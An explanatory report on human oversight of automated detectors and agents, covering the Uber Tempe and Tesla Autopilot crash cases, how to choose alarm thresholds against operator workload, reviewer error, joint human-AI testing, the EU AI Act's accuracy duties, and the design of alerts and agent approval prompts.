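Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". In that second, the system could check that the hazard was real, or the driver could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently.

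After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. The final report shows that emergency braking was available for some emergencies, but not for reducing the force of an unavoidable crash. An early summary, on Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* page, describes emergency braking as simply not enabled under computer control.

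The concern about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms, but needless hard braking would make such crashes more likely.

The delay explains only part of what went wrong. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits at the time, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Uber later let braking force build up four times as fast, which would have cut it to just over 20 mph. But the system had already failed for 4.4 seconds to recognise that Herzberg would cross the car's path, and concern about false alarms doesn't explain that failure.

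The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the Volvo system switched on. The car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, avoided Herzberg in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent closed-course test also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down considerably.

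Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the report is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### What remained for the safety driver

The NTSB describes the driver as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to intervene if a collision was imminent. She had to recognise that moment herself, because the system gave no alert when the delay began. The alert came only in the last fifth of a second, so a driver who took its absence as a sign of safety would have been wrong until then.

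Uber delayed its system's response to hazards to avoid false alarms, and relied on the driver to catch real emergencies during the delay. This is the clearest link in the case between a system's errors and its operator's task. However, the NTSB report gives no false alarm rate, so it can't show whether the trade-off was sensible.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording events easier and that having one person per car let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to pay attention.

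Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". If so, the car's good performance increased the remaining operator's workload. But that is Landsberg's interpretation, and Uber's stated reasons were about the tablet and the number of cars.

The car's good performance may also have made Vasquez less attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, and she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. This explanation is plausible, but data from one driver can't confirm it.

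### Legal outcomes

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. The agency does not assign fault, so this order is not a ranking of blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages cases. Eleven of its 19 findings concern Uber, and two concern Vasquez's attention.

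Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Uber faced no criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case and announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

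### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems they used.

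Elish claims that responsibility may be wrongly attributed to someone who had only limited control over an automated system. People sometimes overstate this as "blame falls on the person with the least control".

The evidence about Vasquez is a serious problem for the stronger version. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators her personal phone was in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

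The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. During those seconds, Vasquez had more control over the outcome than anyone else at Uber. Her case would fit Elish's idea much better if she had been watching the road and the system had left her too little time to act.

Uber had more control in the months before the crash. It chose the delay, the missing alert and the single driver. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked footage of Vasquez.

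Elish's idea is more convincing as a criticism of how little legal responsibility Uber bore than as a defence of Vasquez. A driver can deserve blame for watching a television show while her employer also deserves blame for making her inattention so dangerous, but the criminal case dealt only with the driver.

Calling blame "misattributed" requires some standard for how much the operator deserved. Causal responsibility scores don't supply one, because they leave out duties and excuses. Elish chose her examples to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they can't show how common these are. Experiments in which people blame drivers more than manufacturers suggest that the tendency to blame operators is real, but juries sometimes find the manufacturer liable.

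### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that a Tesla driver and Tesla shared the fault for a fatal crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted before trial.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, and the car was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

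The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking, so attributing the lack of warning and braking to a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms would be a guess.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, and both sides agreed that he could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Tesla also had evidence that he supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour without significantly restricting his use. It also let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads like this one, although the owner's manual said Autopilot's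 steering feature was meant only for highways and limited-access roads.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports the full compensation, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share of it.

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
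| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | | about $243 million |

The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, McGee, but ordered Tesla to pay far more. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they don't have to follow the percentages of fault. McGee had settled a separate lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).

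Tesla says it would owe only $172 million even if the verdict stands, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash Case*. The company argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times the full compensation of $129 million, which would be far more than the jury awarded in punitive damages.

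Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla's conduct did not deserve punishment, noting that the jury had found McGee mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

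### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had repeatedly described Autopilot as safer than ordinary driving. According to the District Court's order, Musk said in 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Tesla's website carried a report purporting to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would make the cars less safe by the end of the following year. He said that whether drivers needed to monitor the car depended partly on how much safer than a person Autopilot had to be.

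That argument uses a performance claim to justify removing the operator's task. But Tesla had not removed that task, and McGee still received instructions from his car to keep his hands on the wheel.

There is little evidence that the claims affected McGee. Nothing in the record showed that he had heard or read Musk's statements, and he didn't believe they had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of people driving hands-free, and he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla's marketing may have contributed to that expectation, but the order doesn't establish that a safety figure did.

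Bloom dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial because Florida law required the plaintiffs themselves to have relied on Tesla's statements. She let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. She wrote that a juror might conclude from McGee's testimony that he thought of himself as a captain with a capable copilot.

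The jury heard some of Musk's safety claims, and Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that this had unfairly prejudiced the case. Bloom rejected the request (Electrek, 2026). The percentages don't show how much weight the jurors gave those claims. They might have divided the blame the same way because of the 23 lockouts and the roads on which Tesla allowed Autopilot.

Courts can read a safety claim in more than one way. In December 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by Tesla investors over the company's marketing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the judges understood Musk to mean that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, not that the technology drove more safely than a person.

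If cars with Autopilot crash less often while their drivers are watching the road, the lower crash rate reflects the driver and the software together. A driver who credits it to the software alone may stop watching, and the rate then no longer applies to that driver.

### Which cases reach investigators and juries

Investigators examined both crashes because somebody died, whereas there is no public inquiry when a safety driver looks up in time to avoid a crash. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB report doesn't include how often the one-second delay prevented a needless emergency stop. The Tempe crash shows how the delay could contribute to a death, but not whether the delay caused more harm than it prevented.

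Few cases reach a jury, so verdicts are an even less representative sample. Fortune reported that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and Fortune (2025) later reported that Tesla had refused to settle *Benavides* for $60 million. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In *Benavides*, the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to use the system. Because the case was unusual, a lawyer would be unwise to treat one jury's assignment of 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla as the normal split between a distracted driver and a manufacturer.

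## Choosing the metric and the threshold

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee had no say in how cautious their cars' software would be. A developer or manager usually sets the threshold, often by looking at a hit rate and a false alarm rate. Those rates alone give little idea of how much checking the system will create, but a few multiplications can turn them into an estimate of the operator's daily workload.

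### From test results to a shift's work

The calculation takes five numbers: the items examined per shift (N), the base rate (b), the hit rate (h), the false alarm rate (f) and the minutes needed per check (t).

- alarms per shift = N × (hb + f(1 − b))
- minutes of checking = alarms per shift × t
- checks per true case = alarms per shift / Nhb, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value
- misses among the "all clear" results = Nb(1 − h)

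The developer can supply h and f from a test. The other three have to come from the workplace, and b is usually the hardest to find. A manager who can only guess at b should do the calculation twice, with a high guess and a low one.

Suppose the baggage detector examines 10,000 bags in an eight-hour shift, and 100 of them contain a threat. One officer does all the searches and, at two minutes each, can open at most 240 bags. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

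| | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 83% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Alarms per shift | 590 | 182 |
| Minutes of checking | 1,180 | 364 |
| Checks per true case | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Misses among "all clear" results | 5 (1 in 1,900) | 17 (1 in 580) |
| Flagged bags the officer can open | 240 | 182 |
| Threats the officer finds | 39 | 83 |
| Threats that get through | 61 | 17 |

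In the developer's test, the middle threshold misses 5 threats and the higher one misses 17. In use, the middle threshold lets more than three times as many threats through as the higher one, because the officer can open only 41% of the bags it flags.

This assumes that the officer picks flagged bags at random. If the screen showed the detector's scores, the officer could open the 240 highest-scoring bags and find about 87 threats. Setting the threshold to produce 240 alarms would have the same result, and passengers wouldn't have to wait while the officer ranked their bags.

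The best threshold depends on staffing. At the middle threshold, two officers choosing flagged bags at random would find 77 threats, fewer than one officer finds at the high threshold. Three officers could open every flagged bag and find 95. An airport with three officers in the morning and one at night might reasonably use a different threshold for each shift.

An average of 240 alarms would also be too many for one officer, because about half of all shifts would bring more. If alarms came independently, an average of about 215 would mean that roughly one shift in twenty exceeded 240. Real alarms tend to cluster, for example when a flight is full of people carrying similar equipment, so a careful manager would aim for an average below 215.

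Operators may also reject a system that raises few alarms if most of them are false, as happened with the stroke detector. A manager should therefore look at the number of alarms operators check per true case, as well as the minutes spent checking.

### Putting a price on each error

A capacity-based threshold starts from the staff available. A cost-weighted threshold starts from the harm each error does, and shows how many staff would be needed. If each item has a reliable probability p of being a real case, the system should raise an alarm when

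p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Here the loss from a miss is the harm that a check would have prevented, minus the loss from the check itself. With the losses used earlier, one unit for a search and 1,000 for a missed threat, the system should flag every bag with more than a 0.1% chance of containing a threat. For the baggage detector, that is close to the low threshold, which catches 99 threats but raises 1,759 alarms. The airport would need more than seven officers to search those bags.

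An airport with one officer is therefore acting as if a missed threat mattered much less. At the setting that produces 240 alarms, the least suspicious flagged bag has about a 1 in 19 chance of containing a threat. That setting would be right only if missing a threat were about 19 times as bad as a search. The airport may have good reasons to accept this ratio, such as other layers of security, but it should know that its staffing implies it.

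The average number of checks per true case can understate how many checks it takes to find the last few cases. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 12 more threats but requires 408 more searches. That is 34 searches per extra threat, compared with the average of 6.2.

Standard metrics also involve judgements about how much each kind of error matters. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, accuracy gives false alarms and missed threats the same weight. On the same assumptions about its scores, a baggage detector tuned for accuracy would flag a bag only if it were more likely than not to contain a threat. It would raise 12 false alarms and reach an accuracy of 99.5%, but miss 40 of the 100 threats. The F1 score, a common metric that combines precision and recall into one number, also doesn't show which kind of error the system makes.

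Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor that reflects its relative importance. They add that it is a moral assumption to think a valid factor exists, since this implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. That objection is serious, but leaving the factor out doesn't avoid the trade-off. Any threshold means some number of extra checks for each extra case found, and whoever chose the threshold accepted that number, even if they never worked it out.

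### Who sets the costs and who pays them

The developer often chooses the default threshold, while the deployer pays for checking the alarms and the operator checks them. Passengers or patients suffer most of the harm from a miss. Each of these groups would probably choose a different ratio of false alarms to misses.

A developer has a reason to prefer a low threshold, because customers and investigators count its misses, while false alarms take up someone else's time. Suppose the developer lowers the baggage detector's threshold from the middle setting to the low one. Its misses fall from 5 to 1, and it can advertise a hit rate of 99%. But the lone officer can open only 240 of the 1,759 flagged bags and, choosing at random, finds about 14 threats. Besides the one threat the detector missed, about 85 get through in flagged bags that the officer had no time to open.

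Investigators looking into any of those 85 would find that the detector had raised an alarm and the officer had not acted on it. The mock jurors who judged radiologists were harshest when the AI had found the abnormality. Lowering the threshold can therefore shift blame as well as work to the operator, even if the developer only wanted to be cautious. Manual permission prompts in coding tools are an extreme case of this.

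A deployer can reduce this incentive by counting any alarm that nobody has time to check as a miss by the whole system. It could also write a minimum hit rate and a maximum number of alarms per shift into the contract, both measured on its own cases. To meet both, the developer would have to build a detector that separates threats from harmless bags well enough.

The deployer is usually best placed to set the costs, because it knows its staffing and must answer to the people it serves. But managers may underestimate how long a check takes, so they should time some checks and ask the operators before settling on a figure.

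### Two thresholds instead of one

A system with two thresholds decides the clear cases itself and sends only the doubtful ones to people. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how many cases that leaves for review. Their system matches records, such as database entries that may describe the same thing, and gives each pair a probability p of being a match. It rejects the pair if p is below a lower threshold L, accepts it if p is at or above an upper threshold U, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

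- review load = the number of pairs with L ≤ p < U
- expected false positives = the sum of (1 − p) over pairs with p ≥ U
- expected misses = the sum of p over pairs with p < L

Suppose that 6,000 pairs have a match probability of 2%, 1,000 have 50% and 3,000 have 97%, and that the thresholds are 10% and 90%. Reviewers get the 1,000 pairs between the thresholds. The system wrongly rejects about 120 matches (2% of 6,000) and wrongly accepts about 90 non-matches (3% of 3,000). The formulas include no errors for the 1,000 reviewed pairs because Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right.

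They then fix a review budget and look for the best pair of thresholds within it. If the aim is to get the most decisions right, reviewers should see the items closest to 50%, where the system is most likely to be wrong. Maximising F1 instead usually requires a lower review band, which need not be symmetrical.

The main formula in the paper counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by accepting everything and reviewing nothing. A footnote lists better options, such as counting all correct decisions or weighting each outcome by how serious its consequences are.

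In simulations with 10,000 items, half of them likely matches, the best F1 score with 20% of items under review was about 0.93 (a perfect score is 1). Each further increase in review improved the score by less. On a batch of real record pairs, where the system was confident about nearly all its decisions, F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% under review.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Muric and Minton had no correct answers for the real pairs, so they calculated the expected errors from the system's own probabilities. An overconfident system would have put too many pairs near 0% or 100%, which would have improved its score and reduced the review load.

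The scheme depends on calibration, which means that 70% of items with a score of 70% are real cases. A score calibrated at one base rate will be wrong at another. If a developer calibrated the baggage detector on a set where half the bags held a threat, a bag with a score of 95% would have only a 16% chance of holding one at a checkpoint where 1% of bags do. With an upper threshold of 95%, and the same assumptions about its scores as before, the detector would class about 132 bags per shift as threats without review, and about 55 of them would be harmless. In the developer's set, fewer than 1% of the bags above that threshold would be harmless.

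### When reviewers make mistakes

Muric and Minton acknowledge that assuming perfect reviewers is a limitation, and explain that they wanted to study the thresholds without the added complication. But the assumption makes review look better than it is. In the record-matching example, reviewers who were wrong 20% of the time would add 200 errors to the 210 that the system makes by itself. Review would still be worthwhile, since the system alone would get about 500 of the reviewed pairs wrong.

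Reviewer errors also limit how wide the review band should be. Suppose reviewers' decisions replace the system's and are wrong at the same rate, e, for every item. Review then reduces errors only for items whose probability lies between e and 1 − e. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, sending them 1,000 items with a probability of 15% would produce 200 errors, compared with 150 if the system rejected them all. Widening the band beyond this range to be safe would add work and make decisions worse.

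Error rates this large are realistic. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts, but the formulas would count all of those commands as caught.

Muric and Minton call it "straightforward" to extend the framework to imperfect reviewers, which is true if the reviewers' error rate is fixed, but the rate probably varies. Items in the middle band are hard for the system and may be hard for people too. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so a larger review load may raise the error rate. A manager therefore needs to measure reviewers' errors at the workload they will actually have, and while they can see the system's output.

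### Testing the person and the system together

An AI's output can make people worse at cases they would otherwise have handled well. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases.

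Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with the AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't.

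Participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants could tell the two groups of patients apart without help. A fall of 100% means they could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about the wrong patients.

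The annotations did little to counter a misleading prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Rayo told Ohio State that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had effects similar to those of predictions, but smaller.

When the nurses used the AI, they got many cases wrong that they found easy on their own but the algorithm struggled with. In separate tests, the nurses and the AI would have seemed to complement each other. A formula that adds a competent reviewer to a competent detector would have predicted that together they would get those cases right.

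An average over all cases can also hide the problem. Suppose the AI is at its best for nine patients in ten, with a gain of 60%, and at its worst for the tenth, with a loss of 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges). The average is then a 43% improvement. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system without learning that its nurses did worse than chance on a tenth of their patients. Buying it might still be right, depending on what happens to those patients, but the hospital would need the separate results to decide.

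Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend Joint Activity Testing, which means testing people with the AI on cases where it does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each group of cases separately. They admit this is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone and takes considerable expertise, but they are developing software to make it easier. Most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants, so a hospital could afford a smaller version, though it would detect only large effects.

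The effect could be larger or smaller on a real ward, because nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, who rated their concern without having to act on it. A nurse at the bedside can examine the patient and may have learned which warnings to doubt. However, AI Frontiers reports that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its senior staff will.

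A joint test before purchase also can't show how often the AI will mislead people in daily use, because the testers choose the cases. Estimating that requires a workplace trial such as the Swedish breast-screening trial, which compared entire screening workflows and counted both readings and cancers detected.

### What the EU AI Act requires developers to declare

The EU AI Act lets developers choose which accuracy metrics they declare in a high-risk system's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Its Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, to give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

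"Accuracy" in the Act means more than the share of correct outputs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a Commission document that defines it as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. A developer could therefore declare a hit rate, a positive predictive value or an F1 score. Annex IV requires the developer to justify the choice in the system's technical documentation, but neither the Act nor current technical standards define a good justification.

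The developer of the baggage detector could probably satisfy the wording by declaring a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, but an airport would still have to work out the number of alarms per shift. There is a good argument that Article 13 requires more, because a change in the base rate is a foreseeable circumstance that affects how many alarms are correct. Recital 74 of the Act also encourages developers to present their metrics clearly and without misleading statements, but a recital only helps interpret the law and creates no duty by itself.

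These duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

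- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include education, law enforcement and public services
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, which would probably include many medical detectors

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A standard on accuracy is still in development. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how developers select, measure and document their metrics, but to let developers decide what error rates are acceptable.

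The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own legislation gives equivalent protection. A hospital buying a detector in 2028 may therefore find the detector's accuracy figures in documents that follow medical-device rules instead. Whichever rules apply, a buyer who wants to know the number of alarms per shift, or how staff performed when the AI was wrong, will probably have to ask for those figures in the contract.

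## Designing alerts, confidence displays and approval requests

After a manager sets a threshold, the interface designer decides how much of the detector's score the operator sees, when it appears and what the operator must do about it. These choices affect the operator's workload and what an investigator will later think the operator should have known.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm uses several thresholds instead of one, so its message tells the operator roughly how likely a threat is. Using the baggage detector's low, middle and high thresholds together would sort 10,000 bags into four groups:

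| Message | Bags | Threats among them | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 182 | 83 | 46% |
| Warning | 408 | 12 | 3% |
| Possibly safe | 1,169 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Safe | 8,241 | 1 | 0.01% |

With a single alarm at the middle threshold, an officer who has time for 240 searches and picks flagged bags at random finds about 39 threats. With the grades, the same officer could open every "danger" bag and 58 "warning" bags and find about 85 threats. But 350 "warning" bags would stay closed. If one of them held a weapon, the record would show that the officer had seen a warning and not opened the bag.

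*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a 2026 experiment on subway security, compared three designs. A binary alarm classed each image as "danger" or "safe", and a graded alarm used four levels like those above. The third design passed on only the images that the system classed as "danger". The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and 30% of the images contained a target. The researchers analysed results from 18 people, six at each level of reliability.

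With the binary alarm, people got better at detecting targets as the system became more reliable. With the graded alarm, they did better at 80% reliability than at 70%, but worse at 90% than at 80%. The researchers think that when a system is nearly always right, its in-between messages give people more decisions to make without much more information. They recommend graded alarms for less reliable systems, and binary alarms or automated decisions for very reliable ones.

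Six people per level is too few to settle this. The comparison between the two kinds of alarm is more credible because each person used both, but the drop from 80% to 90% compares different people. The support for automated decisions comes from trust ratings, because the researchers left that design out of their analysis of detection. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also got no clear benefit from an extra warning level, although their aid was right only 75% of the time.

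The recommendation may also fail where threats are rare. The baggage detector is 95% accurate, but most of its alarms are false, so graded alarms would more than double the number of threats a busy officer finds. Designers should therefore check what share of alarms are correct before choosing between binary and graded alarms.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display attaches a percentage, or words such as "not sure", to each output. Ideally, the operator checks only the doubtful outputs, which saves work. This works only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones and the operator can do better than the AI on the doubtful cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which displaying uncertainty did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

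A display can also raise accuracy without helping anyone spot errors. Suppose an AI is right on 75 cases out of 100, and a person accepts 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If the person gets half of the rejected cases right, they decide 70 cases correctly overall. A display that raised acceptance to 90% for both right and wrong answers would increase that to 72.5, even though the person would accept more wrong answers.

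In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When participants saw that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change participants' decisions.

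Agreement between sources is a good sign in many real systems, so the participants' inference would often be sensible. Ignoring disagreement is harder to defend. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. It lists displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, and steps that force people to think as helpful. But each entry cites a single study, and 20 of the 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise. The review is a useful source of ideas to test, but it can't show that confidence displays fail with professionals.

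General warnings tend to work poorly too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, as did links to sources, which make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

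Screen space is best used for information that shortens the operator's check, such as the suspicious part of an image or a list of the files a coding agent's command will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. A more informative prompt also makes it fairer to hold the user responsible for approving the action.

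### When to interrupt

People act more often on an alert when it interrupts them. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of presenting the same prediction in neurology clinics. When a model estimated a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at 2% or more, the clinician got either a pop-up or only an icon in a side panel. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 with only the icon.

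The trial can't show that the pop-ups helped patients, because there were no recorded suicide attempts in either group over the next 30 days. The model's estimates implied about 19 attempts, so the estimates were probably too high for these clinics, unless the records missed some attempts.

Each new pop-up also competes with the others for clinicians' attention. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 pop-ups a month took about 71 hours of staff time. That is only about five seconds each, but clinicians in some studies ignored as many as 96% of alerts. A hospital that used a pop-up for every prediction would soon lose the advantage that Walsh and colleagues measured.

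*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that AI agents always ask for approval before irreversible actions, such as deleting files or making purchases, but generally not before reversible ones, such as reading files. It also favours asking when an action is costly or unfamiliar, affects other people, or depends on an uncertain interpretation of the user's request. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards avoids interrupting the user, but the user can then only correct the result, so this approach suits actions that are easy to undo.

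Timing also matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an AI assistant offered suggestions about code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of suggestions made just after they had committed finished code, and dismissed 62% of those made mid-task, after they had declined an AI edit. The difference may not be due to timing alone, because someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of it at any time.

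### Fewer questions, or questions in a better order

A designer can also limit how many questions an agent asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty between 1 and 3. Every question starts at 1, with up to 1 added if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking. A clear question that only the user can answer gets a penalty close to 1, while a confusing request for a price already on the product page gets one close to 3.

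Across eight models doing customer-service tasks, limits of one to three questions cut this burden by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their task scores. The users were simulated, so the reduction for real people is uncertain. The limits didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required. This exception matters because an agent that has used up its questions carries on without asking, which would be dangerous if its next question were whether to delete a database.

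One person may have to answer several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or continue with other work. If *p* is the chance that the answer is in the files and *α* the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

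*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. At some point, asking is better than searching again. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

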